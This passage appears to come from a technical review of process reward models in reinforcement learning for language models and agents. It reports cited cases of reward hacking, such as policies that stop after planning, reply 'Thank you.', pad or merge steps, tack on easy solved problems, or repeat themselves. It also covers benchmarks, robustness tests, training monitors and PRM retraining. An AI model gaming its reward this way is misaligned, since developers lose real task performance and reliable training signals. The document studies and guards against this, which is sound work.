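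The remaining cases come from mathematics, where the policy calls no tools and a program can check the final answer. The policy also determines where each step ends, usually by inserting a blank line or a tag. An agent has less freedom over step boundaries because each of its steps ends in a tool call or a message.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on about 8,000 competition-style problems. They built their PRM from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the human labels in PRM800K. The PRM was good for its time, with an average F1 of 57.5 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution. The previous best in the benchmark's own comparison was 56.5.

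Training first used the standard credit assignment in reinforcement learning, where each step's credit is the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps. Training collapsed at training step 25, and by training step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. The policy had learned to describe a plan without solving the problem. When asked for the value of a trigonometric sum, it wrote seven steps with headings about which identities to apply and how to combine the terms, but never calculated a number.

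One rollout from the training run shows why. Its three planning steps scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99, and the six solution steps that followed scored 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32. Each step's credit is the sum of its own score and all later scores. The first planning step's credit is therefore 2.54, so training makes it more likely. The fourth step scored 0.90, but the errors after it reduce its credit to −0.17, so training makes it less likely. Stopping after the three planning steps would have scored 2.71 in total, more than the full attempt.

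The scores look reasonable, and Cheng and colleagues say the PRM was right to give the wrong steps low scores. The policy had also been updated only 25 times, so it had little opportunity to drift. The problem came from adding the scores, because a policy can then earn a higher total by stopping before it reaches a step it might get wrong. When the team credited each step with the lowest remaining score instead of the sum, training with the same PRM stayed stable for more than 200 steps.

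### Writing nothing

That change delayed the hacking, but the policy still eventually hacked the PRM in all of the team's experiments that used it as the only reward. In one run this happened at step 270, when the rate of correct answers dropped sharply and the process reward rose. The policy had learned to reply with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday.", or nothing, and the PRM scored these replies highly.

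Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the PRM scoring each step from only the problem and the text up to that point. Its score therefore can't reflect that "Thank you." is the whole answer. They consider the failure inevitable for PRMs that work this way and suggest PRMs that write out their judgements as a possible solution. Adding a check of the final answer on a tenth of the problems kept training stable, and the best model reached 53.3% on the five benchmarks, compared with 49.3% with the PRM alone.

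Drift is partly responsible, because the solutions in PRM800K are attempts at mathematical problems and a birthday greeting would be an unfamiliar step. But whether collecting new rollouts fixes the problem might depend on what the labels mean. "Thank you." contains no mathematical error, so an annotator who marks only errors might accept it. A label based on the current policy's chance of success would be close to zero, since that policy nearly always stops there.

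### Changing the number of steps

Because the policy controls where steps begin and end, it can also raise its reward by splitting or merging them. In one version of their method, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average step score of the other responses from each step's score. If that average is 0.2 and two responses each have a total score of 0.6, a response with one step ends up with 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, while a response with six steps ends up with 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6.

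The policy learned to write its whole answer without a blank line, so the answer counted as one step and the PRM could give it only one score. One of these answers was about a triangle with two sides of 34 and a base of 32. The policy placed the two equal sides at a right angle, which is impossible with that base, and gave the median to the base as √545 instead of 30. The team fixed this by averaging per token instead of per step.

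Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, saw policies exploit the number of steps in both directions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 17,000 problems. Their PRM, with 14 billion parameters, explains its view of each step in words, marks the step correct or incorrect, and finishes with a verdict y on the answer, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. One of their rewards, for a solution with k correct steps out of n, was

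r = 0.4·k/n + 0.6·y.

If a solution contains one wrong step, adding trivial correct ones raises k/n, the fraction of steps that are correct. Going from 18 correct steps out of 19 to 38 out of 39 adds only about 0.01 to the reward. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so this tiny difference can become a full-sized training signal when the verdicts agree. If all 16 attempts at a problem get the same verdict, and half have the shorter form and half the longer, the advantages are −1 for the shorter form and +1 for the longer.

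The policy padded its solutions. Its solution to one problem about number bases grew from 19 steps at training step 80 to 39 steps at training step 270, and the answer was correct both times. Of the four reward formulas that Rahman and colleagues compared, this one gave the lowest accuracy.

A second formula, taken from earlier work, had the opposite effect, and the policy learned to put everything into one step. The formula gives each step +1/K or −1/K, where K is the number of steps in the solution, and then normalises these rewards over all steps of all attempts. If one solution has a single step and another has ten, all correct, the rewards are 1 for the single step and 0.1 for each of the ten. After normalisation, the single step gets +3.16 and each of the others gets −0.32. Since a step also collects the rewards of the steps after it, the first step of the longer solution gets −3.16,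 even though it is correct.

A PRM that marked every step correctly and never went out of date would have given the policy the same incentives in both cases, so retraining the PRM would not have helped.

In a third design, the policy's drift may also have made the PRM less accurate. The design applies a solution's advantage only to its correct steps if the advantage is positive, and only to its incorrect steps if it is negative. When Rahman and colleagues trained without a penalty on the number of steps, solutions kept getting longer. The PRM marked few steps in these long solutions as incorrect, and the team concludes that it had difficulty judging them. Comparing the PRM's marks with new labels on short and long solutions would show how much accuracy, if any, it lost.

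### Adding solved problems and repeating text

In an earlier set-up, Rahman and colleagues used only the PRM's final verdict as the reward and did not restrict the answer's format. The policy learned to follow a failed attempt with an easy problem that it could solve. For example, when asked how many minutes a walk would take, it answered 2.5 instead of 204. It then multiplied a small matrix by −½, repeated the exercise, and received the full reward of 1.

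With two PRMs that judged individual steps, training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, and accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero. Training with a reward model that judged only the answer also collapsed, but not until about step 400.

The PRMs had been trained to judge one solution to one problem, so a response with a second problem attached was unfamiliar input. This weakness was present from the start, and the policy could exploit it after very little training. The remedy was to require each response to contain exactly one answer with nothing after it. With this rule, a policy trained using the frozen PRM that generated explanations for its scores reached an average accuracy of 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on the true answers. A fixed PRM can therefore be a useful reward for a while, at least in mathematics, if the developer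 closes off the easiest ways to exploit it. Rahman and colleagues suggest, as future work, updating the PRM alongside the policy.

Repetitive responses have also led to collapse. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with process rewards at double their usual weight, combined with final-answer checks on a tenth of the problems. Until step 360, none of the responses with correct answers was highly repetitive. A few were at step 361, and by step 365 both reward and accuracy had collapsed.

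The team tried withholding the correct-answer reward from repetitive responses. The policy then began to repeat itself in different words, which their detector missed because it looked for identical strings. They explain that the PRM could not penalise repetition because its training data had none. The policy had drifted into steps unfamiliar to the PRM, but the answer check was also at fault because it had approved these responses too. Researchers working on Conditional Reward Modeling, another way of training PRMs, also saw repetition, both with an ordinary PRM and with one trained to rank steps.

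### Two PRMs trained on the same solutions

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating a PRM's age from its quality. It compares two PRMs with the same architecture, both trained on the solutions in PRM800K. One learned from the dataset's labels, and the other learned without labels from the judgement of a language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

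They obtain that judgement by inserting a plus sign after each step before a supposed first error and a minus sign after the error. The language model's probabilities for these signs measure how plausible the supposed position is. The team scores several solutions together, because language models judge more reliably when they can compare cases. The PRM then learns to choose the positions that score highest. This method also had a loophole. The joint score could be high when every solution in a batch had its supposed error at the same position, whether or not the errors were real, so the team had to add a correction.

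Policies trained with the supervised PRM as a reward quickly hacked it. Hacking still occurred with the unsupervised PRM, but it was rarer and less severe. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, training with the unsupervised PRM also gave 4% higher accuracy than training on correct answers alone.

Both PRMs were trained on the same solutions, so the age of the data cannot explain why one failed sooner. The difference must come from the errors each PRM makes and how easily a policy can find them. Ordinary tests may not reveal this difference. The unsupervised PRM did about as well as various supervised ones at choosing the best of eight answers.

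It may resist exploitation because Gadetsky and colleagues added a term to its training that discourages overconfident predictions. Less extreme scores give a policy less to gain from any single scoring mistake. Training the supervised PRM with a similar term would show whether the labels or the less extreme scores made the difference.

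## Testing a PRM before and during training

A developer choosing between PRMs usually starts with a benchmark, a fixed set of labelled steps kept out of the PRMs' training data. Two benchmarks now exist for tool-using agents. They can rule out a bad PRM with little compute, but no agent trains against the PRM in either of them, so a good score doesn't show that the PRM's rewards will stay valid as the policy changes. To check that, developers need other tests, both before and during training.

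### Two benchmarks for tool-using agents

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a PRM can pick the better of two actions. Each of its 984 cases contains the history so far, a description of the tools, a correct action and a plausible wrong one. In one case, the user wants some files copied to another folder, but the copy command accepts only names in the current folder. The correct action changes folder first, and the wrong one gives the copy command full file paths.

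The cases come from four existing sets of tool-use tasks. For some cases, Li and colleagues followed a reference solution up to a given step and had a model propose the next action. If the proposal used a different tool or different key arguments, it became the wrong action in the pair. This method isolates single mistakes, but a proposal can differ from the reference and still be right. For other cases, a model attempted the whole task, and a second model found the first wrong step in each failed attempt and wrote a correction. GPT-5, Gemini-3-flash and Claude-4.5-haiku then voted on every pair. Humans agreed with 96% of the labels in a sample of 100 verified pairs.

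Guessing scores 50% on such pairs. PRMs built for mathematics or web navigation scored 49% to 53% on average, so their skill did not carry over to tool calls. The best average, 78.6%, came from ToolPRM-GRPO, a 4-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning on other cases from two of the four task sets, BFCL and ToolSandbox. Claude-4.5-haiku came next with 75.1% and GPT-5 had 74.4%. The averages hide an odd pattern:

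| Accuracy (%) | GTA | ToolTalk | ToolSandbox | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolPRM-GRPO | 84.7 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 86.4 |
| Claude-4.5-haiku | 91.5 | 93.0 | 70.0 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5 | 87.3 | 82.5 | 83.7 | 44.1 |

On BFCL, a set of function-calling tasks, two strong models did worse than chance, although both had voted on the labels. ToolPRM-GRPO leads overall only because of BFCL. Without BFCL, it averages 76.0%, compared with 84.8% for Claude-4.5-haiku and 84.5% for GPT-5. A developer who relies on this benchmark should check some of the BFCL labels by hand.

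A PRM's training method also affects how well it performs on unfamiliar tasks. Two other versions of ToolPRM were trained to imitate labelled examples. On GTA and ToolTalk, which supplied none of their training data, they scored 20.4% and 13.6% lower, in relative terms, than the same model before training. ToolPRM-GRPO scored 21.8% higher than that baseline.

In AgentProcessBench, a harder test from Fan and colleagues, a judge model labels every step of a rollout +1 if it helps, 0 if it is neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it is wrong. Five models produced the rollouts, on tasks ranging from web research to customer-service conversations. Step accuracy is the share of steps on which the judge agrees with the human label. First-error accuracy is the share of rollouts in which the judge finds the same first wrong step as the annotators, or agrees that there is none. Of 20 judges, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview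 in thinking mode did best, with 81.6% step accuracy and 65.8% first-error accuracy. The best open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, scored 68.5% and 52.0%. Newer models may well do better.

These step accuracies are less impressive than they look. Roughly 63% of the steps are correct by the benchmark's statistics, so a judge that marked every step +1 would score about that much, and most of the open models scored less. The judges were also given the complete rollout, while a PRM that scores each step as it happens has only the history up to that step.

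Fan and colleagues examined the errors of two judges, a strong proprietary model and the best open one. Both gave too many +1 labels, which is a harmful bias for training. Neutral steps were the hardest to label, and the usual mistake was to mark them +1. For example, it is often unclear whether listing the files in a folder was useful until the agent later uses the list or doesn't. If a PRM gives +1 for every such listing and training adds up the step scores, the agent can earn ten points by listing ten folders.

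### Why benchmark accuracy says little about training

Li and colleagues tested whether accuracy on their benchmark predicts how much a model helps an agent. They had different models choose the best of eight candidates on GTA and BFCL, and those with higher benchmark accuracy brought larger gains. Models with accuracy below 50% often made the agent worse. But best-of-eight selection doesn't change the policy, and the team leaves the effect of PRMs under heavy training to future work.

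For reward models that score whole answers, *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that benchmark accuracy strongly predicts best-of-N results, but that reinforcement learning results also depend on whether the policy and the reward model descend from the same base model. The supervised and unsupervised PRMs that Gadetsky and colleagues compared show how much performance in these two uses can differ. When the supervised PRM was the only reward, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in under 50 iterations, while training with the unsupervised PRM ran to the end without signs of reward hacking.

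*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that training applies a reward model only to the current policy's outputs, so its accuracy on other models' outputs may be misleading. Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are, and it counts over-rating and under-rating equally, although training amplifies only over-rating. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that developers should judge a PRM by its effect on the policy that learns from it.

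It may be possible to get part of that information with less effort. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which they could compute the true reward exactly. A model explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, and a program lists the features of the request that decided the outcome. The team then corrupted the reward in several ways. Before training, they measured each corrupted reward's selection error, which is how often it scores the worse of two explanations higher, and whether it tends to score explanations too high or too low.

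These two measurements, together with a short trial of how often the reward reached its maximum, predicted the kind of failure. One reward checked only that the cited features were enough to settle the decision. It had a selection error of 21% and scored explanations too high. The model learned to cite eight features where three mattered, and the reward reached 0.94 while the true reward fell from 0.73 to 0.67. A second reward did not distinguish between certain related features, but its selection error was only 3%. Training on it raised the true reward to 0.84 and 0.81 in two runs, compared with 0.84 and 0.91 when training on the exact reward. A third reward scored only whether the decision was right, not the reasons for it. It soon gave every attempt the same score, so the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 steps.

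The over-generous reward did harm in every repeat run with other models and settings, but the amount varied and the team could not explain why. The models were small and explained decisions instead of calling tools. Still, selection error and the direction of the errors are easy to measure for any PRM with trustworthy labels.

### Changing the input, then training against the PRM

A PRM's score should stay the same when only the wording of a step changes, and should fall when the reasoning becomes invalid. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two mathematical PRMs by having GPT-4o edit existing solutions and questions. The table gives the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

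| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the steps wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Change the numbers in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both PRMs pass the first two tests. The Skywork PRM's scores barely change in response to a false assumption, and neither PRM's scores change as much as they should when the solution belongs to another question. Tiwari and colleagues say that Skywork reliably penalises swapped questions and that Qwen largely misses them, which is hard to reconcile with these averages. A search using the PRMs' gradients also found token strings that raised the scores of flawed solutions, though not for every PRM.

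The last test was a closed loop with the PRM as the only reward. The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Overall, PRM rewards exceeded 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, and accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. That policy had learned to answer every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, which contains no error, like the "Thank you." that Cheng and colleagues saw.

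To find out what the Skywork PRM had been rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained policy's solutions to the 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The mean score was 0.246 for the original policy, 0.641 for the trained policy and 0.472 for the rephrased solutions. Rephrasing removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, which must have come from style. Given the accuracy, the other 57% was not real progress either.

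Before training, rephrasing had changed Skywork's scores by only 0.02. That test used the larger Skywork PRM, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a PRM can look insensitive to style on ordinary solutions and still have a style preference that the policy will find during training. The policy tries many more wordings during training than anyone thought to include in a fixed test.

The closed-loop test also used unusually hard problems. The AIME sets 30 problems a year, so 3–4% means about one solved problem. A policy that almost never solves a problem produces almost no correct solutions for the PRM to reward, so it can raise its score almost only by exploiting the PRM. Rahman and colleagues' policies, which started with a stronger model and easier problems, gained accuracy from a frozen PRM once the answer format prevented the worst exploits. Developers running a closed-loop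 test should use tasks that the agent already solves perhaps a third of the time, so that the PRM has a fair chance to help.

Changing the structure of a solution can also change its PRM score, even when the edit doesn't affect whether the answer is right. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 4,687 solutions by adding redundant steps, reordering steps that didn't depend on each other, or inserting words such as "clearly". Redundant steps raised Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's score by more than a tenth in 47.6% of solutions. Math-Shepherd, an older PRM, was more sensitive to order. Weaknesses differed between PRMs, and good accuracy on unedited solutions did not reliably predict robustness to these edits.

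When a solution's score is the mean of its step scores, the effect of padding is simple arithmetic. If k steps have a mean score r and m added steps have a mean score r′, the total changes by

(m / (k + m)) · (r′ − r).

Padding therefore raises the reward whenever filler scores above the average step. A developer can run the same check on tool calls before training by repeating a search that has already succeeded, or by replacing a tool's output with text from another task. If the PRM still gives a high score to the duplicate search, or to the step that uses the wrong text, it will reward the agent for the same behavior during training.

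### What to track during a run

The training run itself still needs monitoring after these tests. The first plot should show process reward and success on held-out tasks, both measured on the same rollouts every 50 or 100 training steps. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats rising process reward with falling success as the sign of over-optimisation, and recommends reporting the two separately. If both are on the same scale, it also helps to track how much the gap between them grows. For example, if process reward rises from 0.50 to 0.70 while success falls from 0.60 to 0.58, the gap (process reward minus success) goes from −0.10 to +0.12. The starting gap reflects how the PRM was calibrated, so only the growth of 0.22 arose during training.

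Success on the training tasks can't substitute for held-out success. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) describes agents that were trained to gain administrator rights on Linux machines and tested on 100 held-out runs every 100 training steps. Held-out success peaked at 87% to 90% and then fell under all four rewards tested, while success on the training tasks stayed high. One of the four was a plain outcome reward, so a fall in held-out success doesn't prove that a step reward caused it. The agent may have overfitted to its training tasks. If the process reward on the same held-out rollouts is still rising, the PRM is the more likely cause.

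A hundred runs per checkpoint is rather few. At a success rate of 85%, the standard error is 3.6 points for one checkpoint and about 5 for the difference between two, so a real fall of 5 points would be hard to detect. With 400 runs per checkpoint, the standard error of the difference drops to 2.5 points.

Other measurements cost almost nothing, because the training program already has the data:

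| Measurement | Change to look for | What may be happening |
|---|---|---|
| Turns per rollout | A steady rise or a sudden fall | The agent collects step rewards, or stops before steps it might get wrong |
| Calls to each tool | Repeated calls, or one tool crowding out the rest | The PRM rewards well-formed calls that don't help |
| Truncated rollouts | A rising share | The agent keeps going until it hits the limit on turns or tokens |
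| Spread of process reward within a group | Close to zero | There is little left to learn from, or GRPO is magnifying trivial differences |
| Drift after tool outputs | A growing tail | The PRM is scoring steps unlike those it learned from |

The number of turns per task should be read together with the success rate. In AgentProcessBench, the weakest of the five agents had a fairly high share of correct steps because it gave up early on hard tasks and so made fewer mistakes. An agent in training could raise its average step score by giving up early too.

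An evaluation should report truncated rollouts separately because averages can hide them. If each turn earns a small positive score and finishing risks a wrong answer, the agent gains by never finishing. Its process reward then looks healthy, and the program may drop the unfinished rollouts from the success rate. Counting them as failures keeps them in that rate.

GRPO learns only from reward differences within a group, so the share of groups with no spread in reward is the share of the batch that is wasted, as in the 137 empty steps that Arunkumar and colleagues recorded. A very small spread can be worse than none, because GRPO magnifies trivial differences, such as the padding in Rahman and colleagues' solutions.

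### Drift after tool outputs

Most training programs report the mean KL divergence from a reference policy, but for agents this average can be misleading. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026), a post by the team lead Aditya Challapally, reports that drift grew most in the text an agent writes after a tool returns its output, while loss, reward, entropy and mean KL stayed stable.

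The post measures drift token by token, with the log-ratio

r = log( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ),

where π is the current policy, π_ref the reference policy and a the token. It then takes the 95th percentile of |r| separately for tokens that follow a tool output and for tokens in text-only contexts. In the text-only contexts this figure stayed level or fell. After tool outputs it kept growing. Tool results bring in text the policy did not write, and the reference policy often gives a low probability to what the agent now writes next.

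An average over all tokens can hide drift in the tokens that follow tool outputs, as an invented example shows. Suppose a tenth of all tokens follow tool outputs, and every token starts with |r| = 0.02. Then a tenth of the post-tool tokens, or 1% of all tokens, drift to |r| = 1, meaning their probability has changed by a factor of 2.7. The mean over all tokens rises only from 0.02 to about 0.03 and the 95th percentile stays at 0.02, but the 95th percentile over post-tool tokens rises to 1.

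Microsoft's post is about unstable training, which can happen when a few tokens with extreme ratios dominate an update. Microsoft ran small experiments and claims only a qualitative pattern, which was weaker when the tools' outputs were constrained. The post doesn't measure PRM errors, but a PRM trained on the old policy's rollouts will also have few steps with extreme ratios in its training data. A growing tail of extreme ratios after tool outputs is therefore a good reason to check the PRM there first.

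### An audit with fresh continuations

Drift shows that the agent's steps have changed, but not whether the PRM still scores them correctly. A direct check is to take states the current policy reaches, try two actions in each, and see whether the PRM gives a higher score to the action that works better.

This test measures how often the action with the higher PRM score also leads to more successes under the current policy. It uses 200 states from recent rollouts, with the environment saved along with the text so that the agent can restart from there. In each state, the current policy samples two different actions and the PRM scores both. The policy then continues from each action 8 times, for a total of 200 × 2 × 8 = 3,200 continuations, and the successes are counted. If the action with the higher score has more successes in 75% of the pairs, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) ≈ 0.031,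 or about 3 points.

That figure allows for the small number of pairs but not for mistakes in the labels, and 8 continuations often put two actions in the wrong order:

| True chances of success | Right order | Tie | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 72% | 14% | 14% |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 56% | 18% | 26% |

If every pair were like the second row, a perfect PRM would agree with the labels on only 83% of the untied pairs. In general, when a share e of the labels is wrong and the PRM's mistakes are unrelated to the labels' mistakes, a true accuracy a shows up as an agreement of

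a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

With a label error rate of e = 0.1, an observed accuracy of 75% corresponds to a true accuracy of (0.75 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.2) ≈ 81%, and the standard error grows from 3.1 to 3.8 percentage points. Ties increase the standard error further by reducing the number of usable pairs. In practice, the correction somewhat overestimates accuracy, because the PRM and the labels are both more often wrong on close pairs.

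Repeating the 8 continuations for a quarter of the pairs and checking how often the two sets of labels agree gives an estimate of e. If one label in ten is wrong, they should agree on about 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the untied pairs.

A developer can learn more from a series of audits, starting before the first update, than from a single one. The label noise stays roughly the same from one audit to the next, as long as the pairs stay about equally close, so much of it cancels in the comparison. Detecting a small decline still takes many pairs. For a fall from 80% to 75% to stand out by two standard errors, each audit needs about 560 pairs, or nearly 9,000 continuations. With 200 pairs per audit, a developer can reliably detect a fall of 10 points but not one of 5. For long tasks, even 200 pairs require a lot of compute. If each continuation uses 65,000 tokens, half of a long software-engineering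 rollout, the 3,200 continuations for 200 pairs use about 208 million tokens.

If the PRM's scores estimate the probability of success, the same continuations also show whether it overrates the actions it scores higher. Each action's excess is its PRM score minus the share of its continuations that succeed, and the test measures how much larger the excess is, on average, for the higher-scored action in each pair. Some difference is normal, because picking the higher score tends to pick a positive error, but it should not grow during training. Label noise averages out across pairs and adds a standard error of less than 2 points with 200 pairs.

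If agreement falls, continuing the same 400 actions with the old policy as well can help to find the cause. This applies a distinction from *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026), which separates the error a PRM makes in predicting the policy that produced its labels from the error that appears because a different policy continues from the step. If the PRM still orders the pairs correctly by the old policy's successes but not by the new policy's, the success rates it needs to predict have changed. If it fails on both, either the steps now differ from those in its training data or it never scored them well, and the audit from before training shows which.

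### Detecting trouble without measuring success

All of this requires the developer to measure success, which can be slow or expensive for agents. In Choudhury's household tasks, an ensemble of PRMs did not reveal a fall in success because every member's score kept rising. He left reliable detection without measuring success as an open question.

Ensembles of reward models for whole answers have the same weakness. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that these ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because their members make similar errors. Ensembles whose members differed from pre-training onwards did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows mathematically that averaging shrinks the members' individual errors but not the errors they share. If the individual and shared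 errors of five PRMs each have a standard deviation of 0.2, averaging reduces the individual part to 0.09 but leaves the shared part at 0.2, which the policy can exploit. PRMs with different base models and data from different policies would probably share fewer errors and so make a better alarm.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) give the most promising later answer in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models on medical and scientific questions, using a judge model to mark each answer against a written list of criteria. Three stronger models also marked some of the answers as a reference. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that all three reference models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine. The training reward kept rising, with no sign that training should stop.

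The paper's alternative, the self-internalization gap, needs no second judge. The policy writes answers with the list of criteria in its context, and the gap is the average per-token difference between the log-probabilities it assigns to those answers with and without the list. The gap is close to zero when the policy already answers the same way without the list as with it. In all four main runs, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the reference models' scores and peaked within 100 training steps of them. With the weak judges, it levelled off or reversed in mid-training.

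This method could work for an agent whose PRM is a judge model with written instructions, since those instructions can go into the agent's prompt. A learned PRM that outputs only a number has no instructions to copy. The method also can't reveal bad criteria. With a strong judge in medicine, models grading by the criteria preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, while the same kind of models without the criteria preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. Each configuration had a single run, and none involved an agent.

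Other methods look inside the models. *InfoRM* (2024) trains a reward model that compresses each answer into a few features, where over-optimised answers lie far from the starting policy's answers. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) confirms this with a standard distance measure. But *InfoRM* reports that the detector doesn't work with ordinary reward models. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) sorts rollouts into groups automatically but needs a strong model to decide which group is hacking. In coding tasks with exploitable tests, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) probed how well the policy could predict what the tests would accept and where they could be fooled. The results forecast later hacking while the visible rate of hacking was still low. These methods could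 help a developer decide when to run an audit, but they haven't been shown to replace one for an agent trained on step scores.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that any such measure becomes a target once developers use it to decide when to stop training or add it to the training objective. Adding it to the objective is far riskier, because every update then optimizes it directly. But choosing a checkpoint by its score also overstates how good that checkpoint is. If ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 85% and each is tested on 100 held-out runs, the highest-scoring one will look about 5 points better than it is. Developers should therefore keep a second set of held-out tasks and use it only once, on the checkpoint they have chosen.

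## Retraining the PRM as the policy changes

If audits show that a PRM is getting worse at ranking the current policy's steps, the developer can refresh it by retraining it on newer rollouts. A refresh can fix all three causes of staleness because the new labels reflect what the policy can now do, the new steps resemble those it now takes, and the training data includes the steps the policy has learned to exploit, along with their real results. This works only if the labels are right, and for long tasks the labels can cost more than the training run.

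### Retraining in rounds

Choudhury trains his household agent in rounds of three stages. First, the current policy plays many games, and the program labels each action with its average outcome, Q̂(s, a). The PRM then learns to predict these labels by minimising

−Q̂(s, a) log Q(s, a) − (1 − Q̂(s, a)) log(1 − Q(s, a)),

which is smallest when the prediction Q equals the label. Finally, the policy trains against the new PRM, and the improved policy plays the games for the next round.

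In the last stage, the policy proposes actions in states stored from the first stage, rather than playing whole games, and learns from the PRM's preferences between those actions. Within a round, the PRM therefore has to score new actions but hardly any new states. The states change when the policy plays again, shortly before the PRM is retrained.

Three rounds raised success on unfamiliar games from 64.9% to 88.1%:

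| Round | Success | Games won out of 134 | Choudhury's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 64.9% | 87 | |
| 1 | 73.9% | 99 | Success levels off when the policy exploits the PRM outside its training data |
| 2 | 85.8% | 115 | Gains come within 150 training steps, because the new PRM learned from more successful rollouts |
| 3 | 88.1% | 118 | The 3-billion-parameter model has probably reached its limit |

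The agent won only three more of the 134 games after the third round than after the second. The standard error of that difference is about 4 percentage points, so the third round may have added nothing. The second round's 12-point gain is more convincing, but its cause is uncertain because Choudhury didn't run two more rounds with the first PRM for comparison. With that PRM, the agent won 82% to 84% of games when it explored better, so some of the gain may have come from a better policy reaching better states.

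The number of rollouts needed for these gains is also unclear. The description of the experiment gives 10,000 per round, but the caption of a later table, which repeats the first three success rates, gives 70,000.

### Updating the PRM at every training step

A developer who has to pay for step labels can't afford to refresh the PRM very often. An implicit PRM avoids this expense by learning from outcomes alone. It is a second language model, π_φ, and its score for a step is a log-probability ratio:

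r(s, a) = β log( π_φ(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ).

π_ref is a reference model, and β is a scaling constant unrelated to the KL penalty. A step scores above zero if π_φ assigns it a higher probability than π_ref does.

The method works because these scores add up. The probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and of the tools' responses. The tools respond in the same way whichever model acts, so their probabilities cancel in the ratio, and the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum. For a rollout τ,

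R(τ) = β log( π_φ(τ) / π_ref(τ) ) = r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_T, a_T).

Training fits the total R(τ) to the outcome. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, which introduced this kind of PRM for mathematics, proves that this also produces the step scores, with no extra training.

The running total also has a meaning. After t steps, it satisfies

r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_t, a_t) = β log E_ref[ exp(R(τ)/β) ],

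where the average is over the ways the reference model might finish the rollout. (The average of π_φ/π_ref over all continuations is 1, which leaves only the ratio for the steps already taken.) The running total is thus a kind of average of the final score, tilted towards the best continuations, and each step's score is the change it makes in that average. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) also reports that adding automatic step labels to the training data brought no further improvement.

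*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used this idea in a method called PRIME, which updates the PRM throughout training. The PRM starts as a copy of the policy. In each iteration, the policy answers a batch of problems and a program checks the answers. PRIME then trains the PRM to predict which answers were right, using σ(R(τ)) as the prediction, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The policy then trains on both the outcomes and the PRM's scores. On difficult mathematics problems, PRIME needed 40% as many samples as training on outcomes alone, and its final results were 6.9% better.

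Cui and colleagues also compared updated PRMs with a frozen one. The frozen PRM was good at distinguishing right solutions from wrong ones at first, but its accuracy fell as the policy trained, while the accuracy of the updated PRMs rose. They conclude that the updates are key to the method. This is direct evidence that a frozen PRM goes stale, but only for total scores on whole solutions. A PRM could get better at predicting outcomes while still crediting the wrong steps.

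*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) makes this objection to implicit PRMs in general, because they train on complete answers but must score incomplete ones. Suppose a PRM should give two steps 0.3 and −0.3 but gives both 0. The total is 0 either way, so only rollouts that contain one step without the other can reveal the mistake. The formula for the running total is exact, but the total reflects a partial rollout's real prospects only if R(τ) is also right for continuations that the training data may not contain.

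### An implicit PRM for agents

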